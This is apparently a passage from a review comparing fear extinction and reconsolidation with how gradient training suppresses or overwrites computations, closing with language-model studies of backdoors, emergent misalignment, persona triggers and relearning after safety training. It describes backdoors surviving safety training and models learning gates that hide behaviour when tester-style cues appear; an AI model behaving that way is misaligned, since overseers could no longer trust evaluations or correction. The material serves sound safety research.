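The same calculation produces several boundary conditions, including the age of the memory. If the rat in the example first hears the tone again after a month, which Gershman and colleagues treat as 200 time units, the old cause has a prior weight of 0.015 instead of 0.143 and a posterior of 0.06 instead of 0.39. They represent a protein synthesis inhibitor by multiplying each association by 1 − *q*, so a drug given after one tone would leave 61% of the day-old association but 94% of the month-old one.

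A stronger memory produces a larger prediction error when the shock is missing. If a weaker shock had brought the association only to 0.5, the error would be smaller and the posterior of the old cause would be 0.62, so the drug would remove more of the association. The argument is less clear when the memory is strengthened with more pairings, as Suzuki's group did in mice, because each extra pairing also adds to the old cause's prior. Ten pairings instead of three would raise its weight from 0.14 to 0.41, which could outweigh the effect of the larger error.

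These derivations are less impressive because the boundary conditions are not firmly established. The meta-analysis by Carneiro and colleagues did not find that a memory's age or strength mattered. However, Gershman and colleagues cite a retrieval-extinction experiment by Johannes Gräff and colleagues that directly compared new and old memories and found the new ones easier to change.

The model treats context as another cue. When Gershman and colleagues made the place of extinction resemble the place of conditioning (0.8 on a scale where the original is 1), retrieval-extinction reduced renewal more than when the two places had nothing in common. They suggest this could explain why Chan's group failed to replicate the original result. Monfils had altered the conditioning box for extinction but kept it in the same room, while Chan used different boxes in different rooms. But Chan's rats showed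 more renewal with the reminder than without it, and a reminder that fails to retrieve the old cause would not obviously increase renewal.

Jacek Debiec and colleagues found that reminding rats of one cue makes their memory of another vulnerable to an amnesic drug if they learned about the two cues together, but not if they learned about them separately. The model also explains this result, because it assigns cues that appeared together to the same latent cause, and retrieving that cause makes both associations vulnerable.

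### Removing the shock gradually

If abrupt change leads a rat to infer a new cause, then gradual change should allow an experimenter to overwrite the fear without a drug or a reminder. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this before the full model appeared. Rats had three pairings of a tone with a shock, and a day later they heard 24 more tones in the same box. One group had no more shocks. The gradual group had shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A third group had shocks on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent before stopping. No rat was shocked on the last nine tones.

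The third group is a good control because its schedule matches the gradual one except that one shock came on tone 13 instead of tone 3. Any difference between these two groups must come from the order of events, not the number of shocks.

| Extinction | Freezing at the end of extinction, then 30 days later | Freezing at the end of extinction, then after two shocks without a tone (other rats) |
|---|---|---|
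| No shocks | 24%, then 28% | 13%, then 54% |
| Shocks become rarer | 30%, then 22% | 26%, then 32% |
| Shocks become more frequent | 27%, then 34% | 23%, then 56% |

Gradual extinction reduced both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, but the result for reinstatement is much more convincing. After ordinary extinction, freezing rose only four percentage points in 30 days, which left little spontaneous recovery to prevent, and part of the gradual group's advantage arose because it froze more at the end of extinction. In the reinstatement test, the gap was over 20 points. However, the gradual group also froze less before the tone began, so some of the difference may reflect less fear of the box.

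Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Corrigendum*, removed one rat that they had included by mistake and corrected the statistics. The main results did not change, but the correction drew attention to the fact that both groups that had received shocks during extinction froze more a day later than the group that had not. This is awkward because a rat whose fear had just been overwritten should not have been more afraid than one whose fear was only inhibited. The researchers suggest that the shocked groups had extinguished less, and point out that this should have made a later return of fear more likely.

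A bigger problem for the theory was that the original latent-cause model could not reproduce the difference between the gradual group and its control, although the theory had inspired the experiment. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports this failure and describes a revised model that does reproduce the difference. In the revised model, the rat settles on the most probable history of causes between sessions and discards its uncertainty about the rest. It also learns faster from shocks than from their absence and tends to repeat what it did on the previous trial, and old causes always keep some minimum prior weight. With these changes, the rat infers one cause throughout gradual extinction but two in the other procedures.

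The researchers adjusted the revised model's nine parameters to match the results of a few groups of rats. Even then, the model ranked the groups correctly by how much they froze but did not match the amounts. The gradual-extinction result supports the general idea that abrupt change protects an old memory, but it is poor evidence for the model's equations.

### Weaker and weaker shocks

Experiments in a different laboratory have since supported the general idea. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, made the shock weaker instead of rarer. After conditioning at 0.8 milliamperes, the gradual group received shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamperes on the next three days, followed by tones alone. The comparison group heard tones alone throughout. In six experiments, most with eight rats per group, the gradual group generally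 showed less return of fear two or three weeks later.

Two of the experiments tested simpler explanations. Weak shocks might make a rat think of shocks in general as less unpleasant, or a shock given during extinction might later remind it of extinction instead of conditioning. If either were true, the order of the shocks should not matter much. But rats that received the same weak shocks in a scrambled order showed as much reinstatement as rats given ordinary extinction. Going straight to the weakest shock for one or three days did not help either.

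In three experiments that measured both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, the gradual group showed a significant advantage on only one of the two tests, and not always the same one. The evidence is stronger when all six experiments are pooled. Across 46 rats given gradual extinction and 47 given ordinary extinction, the difference in spontaneous recovery was about 0.9 standard deviations.

In two further comparisons, Kennedy and colleagues started the gradual reduction either in a different place from conditioning or three weeks after it. Each change reversed the result, and gradual extinction was followed by more fear than ordinary extinction. This would be expected if the new place or the delay had already led the rats to infer a new cause, because they would then have learned about shocks under both that cause and the original one. The result contradicts a rival model by Cochran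 and Cisler, which Kennedy and colleagues had used for their predictions. In that model, only errors about the shock can create a new state. The result better fits the model of Gershman and colleagues, in which both time and place affect which cause the rat infers.

Another group, led by Popik, found that going straight to a weak shock did make extinction last. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this happened because Popik's rats had learned with a shock of 0.5 milliamperes, so the drop to 0.1 was smaller than the drop from 0.8. This is a reasonable use of the theory, but comparing two laboratories cannot confirm it. An experiment that varied only the first shock would test it and be easy to run.

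The human evidence is limited. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, taught 31 people to expect a blast of air after seeing a virtual spider or scorpion and found less reinstatement when the blasts became gradually less frequent. A later study, *The effect of gradual extinction training*, was meant to test renewal and relearning but could not, because people in the gradual group were still responding more to the dangerous cue when extinction ended. The method carries this risk because every shock during extinction also gives the learner a reason to stay afraid.

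### Memories as states of a network

The latent-cause model describes what an animal infers but not how its neurons do it. Osan, Tort and Amaral (2011), in *A Mismatch-Based Model for Memory Reconsolidation and Extinction in Attractor Networks*, had earlier modelled memory with a network of 100 simulated neurons. Such a network stores a memory as an attractor, a pattern of activity that it settles into when part of the pattern is present. One attractor represents the chamber with a shock, and extinction can add another for the chamber without a shock.

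Two processes change the connections. The first is Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together and weakens it when the sending neuron is active but the receiving one is silent. The second weakens the connections that caused the network to recall something that does not match the current situation. Osan and colleagues assume that anisomycin blocks the first process but not the second.

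Their other main assumption is that the longer an animal spends in the chamber without a shock, the less the situation resembles the original memory. They express this as a number, *t*, and find three outcomes.

- At *t* = 1, the network recalls the shock memory and there is almost no mismatch. Nothing needs correcting, and anisomycin has no effect.
- At *t* = 6, the network still recalls the shock memory, but it no longer fits well. Mismatch weakens its connections while Hebbian learning rebuilds them. With anisomycin there is no rebuilding, and the fear is lost.
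- At *t* = 10, the situation is so different that the network forms a new attractor. The old connections are left alone, and anisomycin blocks the extinction memory instead.

The network thus reproduces the trace dominance pattern. It also accounts for the experiments in which a second drug protected a memory from anisomycin: turning off the weakening process has no effect on its own, but it prevents the amnesia. Strengthening the original training moves the boundaries, so a re-exposure that would have produced extinction instead leaves the old memory open to disruption.

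In the network model, one long extinction session creates a new attractor and leaves the old one intact, but six sessions of intermediate length gradually weaken the old one, because the network keeps recalling it in a situation that does not quite match. Both models therefore predict that moderate mismatch favours overwriting, although one treats the brain as performing statistical inference and the other treats it as a set of connections.

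However, as Gershman and colleagues point out, Osan's model does not represent the time between trials, so in the model every gap between a reminder and extinction should have the same effect. The model's results also depend heavily on the situation drifting away from the memory as the session goes on, which the researchers assumed rather than derived.

Helfer and Shultz (2019), in *Neural-network models of memory consolidation and reconsolidation*, model why retrieval makes a memory fragile. In their network, retrieval replaces stable AMPA receptors with unstable ones, which disappear within hours. The connection then loses its strength unless input from the hippocampus helps restore the stable receptors. Damage to the hippocampus soon after retrieval therefore erases an old memory in the simulation, as it does in rats, while the same damage without retrieval does not.

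If the model is right, injecting a peptide that prevents synapses from removing the stable receptors into the part of the cortex that holds the old memory should protect that memory from later damage to the hippocampus. But in this model every retrieval without a shock triggers the exchange of receptors, so it cannot explain why some reminders destabilise a memory and others do not. The longer account, *A Computational Model of Systems Memory Reconsolidation* (Helfer and Shultz, 2019), cites evidence that retrieval removes stable receptors from the hippocampus when a memory is a day old and from the cortex when it is 30 days old. If so, an experimenter who examines the wrong region could miss the change.

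### How well does the theory hold up?

Much of the latent-cause model's apparent success comes from reproducing results that researchers have since questioned. Gershman and colleagues published it before the Leuven team's failed replication and before anyone had re-analysed the original human data. They simulated Schiller's second experiment, in which fear returned only for the square left out of the reminder, and the model reproduced that result. If the effect in people is absent or very small, reproducing it counts against the model. Ni and colleagues suggest that retrieval-extinction works only when it leads people to infer the same cause throughout, which might explain the mixed results. But unless someone measures the inference separately, this explanation is as circular as saying that the reminder failed to destabilise the memory.

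The explanation of the gap can also be adjusted considerably. Gershman and colleagues chose a maximum of three rounds of updating because it best matched the data, though they report that the general pattern does not depend strongly on this number. The number does matter in the example above, because after two rounds the old cause would still have been the less likely one.

The time scale is a more serious difficulty. At 20 units to a day, the successful gap of 3 units would last 3.6 hours and the unsuccessful gap of 100 units would last five days. The rat experiments compared gaps of 10 minutes or an hour with a gap of 6 hours. Six hours would be 5 units, for which the same calculation gives the old cause a posterior probability of 0.76, so a six-hour gap should have worked too. Gershman and colleagues call their choice of units somewhat arbitrary and do not use a constant scale (a month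 is 200 units instead of 600). A version with realistic times might still work, but they have not shown that it does.

The paper proposes a test. If the rat has to keep thinking about the reminder during the gap, distracting it should abolish the benefit. Schiller's participants watched television during the gap, which should also have distracted them, yet theirs is one of the results the model is meant to explain.

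The model has trouble explaining some other findings. It gives no obvious reason why a few tones *after* extinction should work as well as a reminder before it, since by then the rat should attribute every tone to the new cause. It also changes the old association during the extinction session itself, so it does not predict that rats would still be afraid three hours later and lose their fear only afterwards. The reconsolidation account explains this delay better. The model also predicts that extinction that starts soon after conditioning should overwrite the fear, because events close in time probably share a cause. In the example, the old cause would have a posterior probability of 0.89 for a tone one time unit after the last pairing. But early extinction is generally less lasting than late extinction.

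The theory uses one set of rules for conditioning, extinction and the effect of a reminder, with no separate reconsolidation process. A memory becomes open to change whenever the animal thinks its cause is active again. Gershman and colleagues suggest that researchers should think of the gap after the reminder as an "updating interval" and pay less attention to the reminder itself. Lasting extinction after a reminder would therefore not be evidence that retrieval had made a stable memory unstable, even if the old association had been overwritten. The model can also accommodate the view that amnesic drugs only block retrieval. When Gershman and colleagues added the drug's effect on the body as another cue, a second dose before the test brought the memory back, as Gisquet-Verrier had found. This flexibility is useful for comparing explanations, but it means that we can't use either result to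 judge whether the theory is right.

The 2026 preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers a more direct challenge. It proposes that animals mainly store how often a reward was preceded by a cue, not how often the cue leads to a reward. Under this theory, ordinary extinction cannot change that record because it contains no rewards, but rewards that arrive without the cue can change it.

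The key experiment used two tones, each followed by sugar water half the time. Mice first heard tone A without any reward for five daily sessions and stopped licking in response to it. They then had sessions with only tone B, which was still rewarded. A latent-cause model predicts that the memory of tone A would be safe from change by then, because the mice would already have assigned its unrewarded trials to a new cause. But after the experimenters extinguished the responses to both tones and started rewarding the tones again, the mice relearned tone B quickly and tone A much more slowly. Mice that had only ordinary extinction relearned both at the same speed, so the extra unrewarded trials with tone A do not explain the difference.

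Slow relearning is weak evidence of erasure, as the older fear experiments showed, although this experiment made the comparison within each mouse. The result may also apply only to rewards. The equivalent treatment for a learned fear would be to give shocks without the tone, which is how experimenters bring back an extinguished fear (reinstatement).

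## When gradient training overwrites a computation and when it adds a gate

When engineers train an artificial neural network to stop doing something, the unwanted output disappears, but the computation behind it may remain, much as a fear memory may remain after extinction. A network is easier to study than a rat because researchers can read all its connections and know the exact rule that changes them.

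### Which weights a training step changes

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. In gradient descent, the standard training method, the network processes an example and every weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error in the output. For a single weight, the step is

change in weight = learning rate × activity entering the weight × error signal at its output

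Gradient training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of its input unit multiplied by an error signal, which measures how much the final error depends on the unit that the weight feeds. If either the activity or the error signal is zero, the weight doesn't change. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is the same formula for a one-layer network, so it also leaves the weight of an absent cue unchanged.

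A computation that is inactive during training therefore gets almost no direct correction. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) derive this for a simple network that represents each feature of its input as a direction in the activity of its units. If a new task activates none of the features that an old task used, the expected change to the old features is zero. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) reach a similar result for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network. In their linear model, fine-tuning changes the network's internal features only along directions that the new data contain.

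Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, tested this directly in small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each compressed 16 inputs into four units. They trained 30 networks to stop reconstructing one input, B, and then trained them only on the other 15 outputs. When they held B at zero in the training data, the overall size of the weights that carry B into the network stayed at 0.2000. When B appeared as usual, the same training reduced it to 0.0025.

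There are two main exceptions. The first is weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whether or not it is active. A decay of 0.01% per step would halve an unused weight in about 6,900 steps. But it would shrink a gate just as fast and also remove useful computations that the training data did not activate.

The second exception is that computations share weights. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network gave 2% higher accuracy than training only the last layer on data like the training data, but 7% lower accuracy on data from other sources. Their explanation is that the last layer, which all inputs share, adapted to the changed features of familiar inputs, while the features of unfamiliar inputs changed little. Depth makes this worse because a feature in a late layer depends on every layer before it.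 Masip and colleagues found some forgetting in deeper networks even when two tasks shared no features.

Sharing can also make a feature harder to read without changing its own weights. In the autoencoders that never saw B during the later training, a linear detector's score for detecting B from the four units fell from 0.87 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more flexible detector scored 0.93 both before and after. So even when a feature's weights receive no direct correction, the network's behaviour may still change.

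### A linear example

Suppose that a network has the output

*y* = *vh* + *u*₁*g*₁ + … + *u*ₙ*g*ₙ

Here *h* is an old feature, such as the tone, and *v* is the strength of its association with the output. The *g*ᵢ are *n* features of the training context, such as the smell of the extinction chamber, and the *u*ᵢ are their weights. At the start *v* is 1 and every *u*ᵢ is 0, so the old feature produces an output of 1. We now train the network to output 0.

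If every feature has an activity of 1, all the weights fall by equal amounts because they share the same error. Training stops when each has fallen by 1/(*n* + 1), because the output and the error are then both zero. The old weight ends at *v* = *n*/(*n* + 1).

| Features active during training | Final value of *v* |
|---|---|
| Old feature and one context feature | 0.5 |
| Old feature and nine context features together | 0.9 |
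| Old feature and nine context features, one at a time in mixed order | 0.1 |
| Old feature alone | 0 |
| Context features alone | 1 |

The network trained with nine context features now outputs 0 when they are present, as required, but 0.9 when they are absent. This is renewal, and it happens even though nothing in the training rule is designed to protect the old association.

A result in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) explains why. When many sets of weights would fit the new data, gradient descent in a linear model ends at the set nearest to the starting weights. Setting *v* to zero would move the weights a distance of 1, but lowering all ten weights by 0.1 has the same effect on the output and moves them only 0.32.

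More training of the same kind does not help, because there is no error left to correct. This is one possible reason very long extinction did not prevent renewal in the experiments Bouton describes.

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) gives this account of extinction in animals. The click experiment by Charles and colleagues seemed to count against it, because the extinction chamber did not reduce fear of the click. Paskewitz and colleagues account for such results by adding features that are active only when a particular cue and context occur together. A feature for "this tone in this chamber" would reduce fear of the tone but not of the click, and the arithmetic above would be the same.

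The third row of the table is the useful one for overwriting the association. When training rotates through the nine contexts, it corrects each context weight on only a ninth of the examples but corrects *v* on all of them. Paskewitz and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why extinction in three different chambers reduces renewal more than extinction in one. Moving to a new chamber removes the previous chamber's safety signal, so the surviving association produces an error again.

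Presenting two extinguished cues together should also bring the error back. Suppose two cues start with weights of 1 and share one context feature. Extinguishing them in alternation leaves each cue's weight at 0.67 and the context's at −0.67, so the two cues together produce an output of 0.67. Training that output to zero lowers each cue's weight to 0.44. Rats show less return of fear after this procedure, but combining three cues protected the rats less than combining two, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

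### Candidate conditions for overwriting

The example suggests that training overwrites a computation if the computation is active, the error signal reaches it, and there is no easier way to suppress the output. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

A suppressing route is "easier", and so takes more of the correction, if it has more weights, more active features or weights that change faster. Training leaves *v* at 0.9 if there are nine context features, one context feature three times as active as the old feature, or one whose weight has nine times the learning rate.

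Training can overwrite a computation only if the error reaches it, and this matters most when a gate multiplies the old computation instead of subtracting from it. Suppose the output is *y* = *cvh*, where *c* is the gate and all three factors start at 1. The correction to *v* is then proportional to *c*. If *c* and *v* change at the same rate, both shrink towards zero. If the gate changes ten times as fast, it closes while *v* is still 0.95, and a closed gate blocks the error signal as well as the output. After that, *v* receives no correction, even if the old feature is fully active on every later example.

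Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a larger version of this. Their network had two sets of weights, each multiplied by its own gate. It alternated between two tasks in long blocks, with no signal indicating the current task. In the early blocks, both sets of weights changed to fit the current task, overwriting what they had learned for the previous one. Later, each set settled on one task and the gates switched between them. This happened when the gates changed much faster than the weights (about 43 times faster in the main simulation) and a penalty kept the gates positive and bounded. Without those constraints, the network kept overwriting what it had learned for the previous task.

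Sandbrink and colleagues prefer the gated solution because it preserves old knowledge, but that makes it a failure for someone trying to erase a computation. Their network also benefited from long blocks of one task, which fits the advice to mix contexts when trying to overwrite a computation.

The autoencoder experiment by Samanta and colleagues complicates the conditions. They first suppressed B while holding fixed the weights that carry inputs into the network, so only the output side could change. In 100 networks trained this way, the B output was useless as a detector (0.505). Restoring only the output unit's bias, which sets how much input the unit needs before it responds, raised the score to 0.815. The experiment's design guaranteed this gating. When the researchers let the input weights change at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501).

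In the later stage of training, the penalty on B's own output did little to overwrite B. Training only that output left B's input weights at 0.1756, probably because the output was already near zero and passed little error back. Training only the other outputs reduced the weights to 0.0025. B was unrelated to the other inputs, so its activity in the four shared units disturbed their reconstruction, and that error persisted after B's own output was near zero.

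Training may therefore remove an unwanted computation because it interferes with something else that training rewards. If it does not interfere with anything, a gate on its output removes the only error that would have changed it. The flexible detector still found even the heavily reduced B, with a score of 0.72. Adding a little noise to the four units brought the score down to chance.

Masip and colleagues saw a similar weakening in a more realistic network, an image classifier that learned five pairs of categories one after another. The features important for earlier pairs weakened as they stayed active while their usefulness changed. Building a new readout from the altered features restored much of the lost accuracy only for the first pair, so most of the forgetting involved more than a broken connection to the output. Masip and colleagues describe this case study as preliminary.

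### Behaviour that training never samples

In reinforcement learning, a network acts, receives a reward, and becomes more or less likely to repeat what it did. It trains on its own behaviour, so a penalty can directly affect only behaviour that occurs.

If a network does something harmful once in 100,000 attempts and training includes 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that the behaviour never occurs during training and so is never penalised. If the behaviour depends on a cue missing from the training environment, it will not occur however long training lasts. This is the last row of the table, where *h* is absent and *v* stays at 1.

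Rewarding one behaviour indirectly makes the others less likely, because the probabilities of all the possible actions in a situation must add up to 1. In the usual method, though, the push against an action that was not taken is proportional to the probability it already had, so a rare action gets very little. Weights that the rare action shares with common behaviour may also change, but not necessarily in the desired direction.

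Provoking the behaviour during training and penalising it makes the computation active and gives it an error, but adding a gate can still be easier than overwriting the computation. If all the provoked examples share a recognisable feature, such as a style of wording that only testers use, the network can learn to suppress the behaviour when that feature is present. To avoid this, the examples would need to vary in everything except the behaviour itself. These conclusions about reinforcement learning follow from the update rule, but the experiments above did not test them.

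### Gates and latent causes

In the latent-cause model, *q* determines how much of a correction reaches the old association. The closest equivalent in machine learning is the mixture of experts, a set of small networks with a gating network that sets how much each contributes. Jacobs (2008) sets out the mathematics in *Mixtures-of-Experts*. Each expert's error is multiplied by its posterior probability, which depends on how much weight the gating network assigned it beforehand and how well it predicted the outcome.

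This reproduces the two opposing effects of prediction error. Suppose an old expert predicts 1 and a new one predicts 0, with equal prior weights and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the outcome is 0. The old expert's posterior is 0.12 and its error is 1, so its correction is proportional to 0.12. If it had predicted 0.5, the smaller error would have changed it more, because its posterior would be 0.38 and its correction would be proportional to 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19.

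In most networks, a large error does not protect the old weights. With the squared error used in the linear example, doubling the error doubles the correction, however large the error is. An ordinary network can store the new lesson separately only if its features already distinguish the new situation from the old.

Some large language models use experts and send each input to only a few of them. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that keeps certain experts permanently selected, so that they always receive gradients. The method is meant to preserve information, but it also relies on the fact that selection determines which weights training can change.

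### Where the analogy with reconsolidation stops

Ordinary network weights can change at any training step in which they receive activity and an error signal, so retrieval does not have to destabilise them first, and there is no limited window for changing them. In plain gradient descent, a pause of ten minutes or six hours between two examples makes no difference. A reminder before training would have no effect by itself, because the old feature has to be active during the corrective examples.

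Ordinary extinction already meets that requirement in one sense, because the animal hears the tone on every trial. If the analogy holds, the fear survives because the animal can more easily learn to suppress it in that context, or because the animal infers that the old cause is no longer active. Varied contexts and gradual change would then be better models for network training than the ten-minute gap.

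An artificial system can have something like reconsolidation, but only if researchers add it. *A Computational Model of Systems Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation* (2017) adds dynamics copied from synapses to a network's connections. *ZenBrain* (2026), a memory design for AI systems, applies the idea to a store of written entries outside the network's weights. It edits or extends an entry after a small or moderate prediction error and writes a new one when the error reaches 0.7. According to its documentation, the thresholds meant to protect stable memories have no effect because the updating code never reads them.

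The idea of weakening a pattern in a network by activating it is older than retrieval-extinction. *Dreams, Endocannabinoids and Itinerant Dynamics in Neural Networks* describes a procedure that John Hopfield and colleagues published in 1983. They excited an overloaded network at random and let it settle, usually into a spurious pattern such as a mixture of several memories. They then slightly weakened the connections that supported that pattern. After several rounds, the memories they wanted to keep became stable again. The paper suggests that dreaming sleep weakens overlearned memories, such as strong fears, in a similar way. Unlike gradient descent, Hopfield's procedure needs no error signal, and it weakens whichever pattern is active, even if it is a memory worth keeping.

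Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. In *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, Xu and Strohmer (2025) cite retrieval-extinction among several memory procedures that offer "intuitive and empirical support" for their approach. The failed replications of retrieval-extinction make that support weaker than Xu and Strohmer suggest. They also judge success by what the model's outputs reveal, and a good enough gate could pass such a test.

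The comparison between reconsolidation and gradient training rests on the form of the update rules, and no experiment has established it. The arithmetic of the linear example would hold even if every retrieval-extinction result were false, so it provides no evidence about what happens in an amygdala. It also does not settle what happens in a large network, where nobody can list all the features through which training might suppress an output. Samanta and colleagues say that their small autoencoder does not establish how unlearning works in language models.

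## Evidence from trained language models

A language model is a large network that learns to predict text. Developers often fine-tune these models to stop some unwanted behaviour. Researchers can adapt most of the recovery tests developed for animals to find out whether this training overwrites the computation behind the behaviour or only suppresses it.

### Recovery tests for a network

Researchers can test a language model for a counterpart of renewal by giving it prompts unlike those in the corrective training. If the behaviour returns, at least part of the computation that produced it has survived.

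Researchers can test a language model for fast relearning by briefly retraining it on examples of the behaviour. A quick return is weak evidence by itself that the behaviour was never erased, because a capable model can learn many things quickly the first time. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with that of a model that never learned the behaviour and is given the same retraining. Retraining on unrelated material is closer to reinstatement, since it includes no examples of the behaviour, but it also needs a control.

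Researchers can also activate a network's internal features directly, much as light activated tagged cells in amnesic mice. The results call for the same caution as those in mice, because direct activation may bypass whatever the training changed.

Spontaneous recovery has no counterpart in a network whose weights are frozen, because the same prompt produces the same output probabilities a year later. A model may start misbehaving months after its release because people have begun to send it different prompts, but that would be renewal.

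### Early evidence of gating

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The network seems to have learned to get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability, and a linear detector could still recover the number of *a*s from the network's internal activity. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. In this case, though, fine-tuning favored keeping the old computation because it was useful for the new task.

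Their second experiment was closer to removing an unwanted behaviour. They trained small language models to write stories, some with a plot twist, and fine-tuned them in several ways to leave the twists out. They then trained these models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a control model whose original training had contained no twists.

The control wrote twists in 12% of its stories at the start, 31% after 30 training steps and 44% after 300. Only two of the six fine-tuned models also started at 12%. They reached 56% and 44% after 30 steps, and 69% and 81% after 300. Their faster recovery suggests that part of the ability had survived, but the percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the researchers probably scored about 16 stories each time, and 44% against 31% would be seven stories against five. The training error is stronger evidence, because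 it soon fell lower in the fine-tuned models than it ever did in the control.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found units in GPT2-medium, an early language model, that make offensive words more likely when active. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model on about 6,000 pairs of texts, making the inoffensive text in each pair more likely and the toxic one less likely. The model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

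The weights of the toxic units had barely changed. Small changes across earlier layers had shifted the activity reaching these units, so they responded less. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of seven toxic units by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458. The direct comparison of the weights is better evidence that the toxic units survived, because a tenfold increase could also compensate for real damage, as stronger light did in the amnesic mice.

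DPO trains on the toxic texts as well as the harmless ones, so the toxic units were presumably active during the correction. They probably survived because slightly changing many other weights reduced the error more easily, as with the nine context features in the linear example. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO favours such changes because it penalises departures from the model's original behaviour.

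Other early work concerned backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and the behaviour survived safety training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues report in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) that adversarial training could even strengthen the behaviour. In this method, researchers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

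Ordinary safety examples would rarely contain the trigger, so they would leave the harmful computation inactive. The adversarial prompts may have failed because they shared a recognisable feature, which would have made a gate easy to learn.

### Renewal after harmless training

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried to reverse this in OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. The misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard test questions. But when the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. GPT-4o gave no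 misaligned answers before any fine-tuning.

The behaviour had returned in a context similar to the original one, but only rarely. Under the same instruction, models trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. Models trained only on insecure code were probably at least as bad, so the harmless chats seem to have removed most of the behaviour even in a context they did not include. This could be because the model uses some of the same weights for conversation and code, so correcting its ordinary conversation may also change the computations it uses to write code.

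The mixed training made the misaligned behaviour depend much more strongly on context. Without the coding instruction, fewer than 0.4% of those models' answers were misaligned. The models were trained on the harmless and insecure examples together, so they could learn from the start that the context determined which behaviour to produce. They had never shown the misaligned behaviour in all contexts, so this was not a failed attempt to remove it.

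A gate can also depend on features that a tester would not think to try. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, but with it they nearly always did. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. If a renewal test finds nothing, the tester may therefore not have tried the right context.

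### Training with and without the trigger

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor's trigger has to be present during the correction. They studied eight backdoors in language models from three families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, and the behaviours they triggered included switching to French, writing in capitals and printing "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, with the trigger inserted into 1% of the samples without the behaviour it normally produced. They trained a control model on web text with no triggers.

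In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, training on text without triggers left the backdoors working, while training with a trigger suppressed that trigger's backdoor. This supports the claim that training can change a computation only when it is active.

However, removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others whose triggers never appeared in training. Teaching the model to ignore the trigger for German or capitals also suppressed the French backdoor, but removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected the French one. Bouger and colleagues suggest that such transfer occurs when two removals change the network's internal activity in similar ways. If so, training can change a computation without presenting its trigger, by activating other computations that share its weights.

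This experiment measured how often the triggers still worked, which a gate would also reduce. For example, the model might have learned to ignore any odd sequence of words, though that should also have stopped the "Bob" backdoor, which mostly survived the removal of the other kinds of backdoor.

### Correcting a bad answer halfway through

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, also tested relearning. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. They corrected it in several ways, each with the same 500 safety questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and received higher rewards for better ones.

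A partly corrected model seldom misbehaves, which leaves reinforcement learning little to penalise. In their method, PEARL, He and colleagues saved harmful answers from the uncorrected model and cut each off at a random point near the beginning. The model being trained had to continue from there, and better continuations earned higher rewards. The correction therefore came after the misbehaviour had begun.

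The researchers then retrained the corrected models on the original 6,000 examples of insecure code for up to three passes, or 18,000 examples in total. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Corrective training | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (apparently the original model) | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
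| Supervised fine-tuning from cut-off bad answers | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
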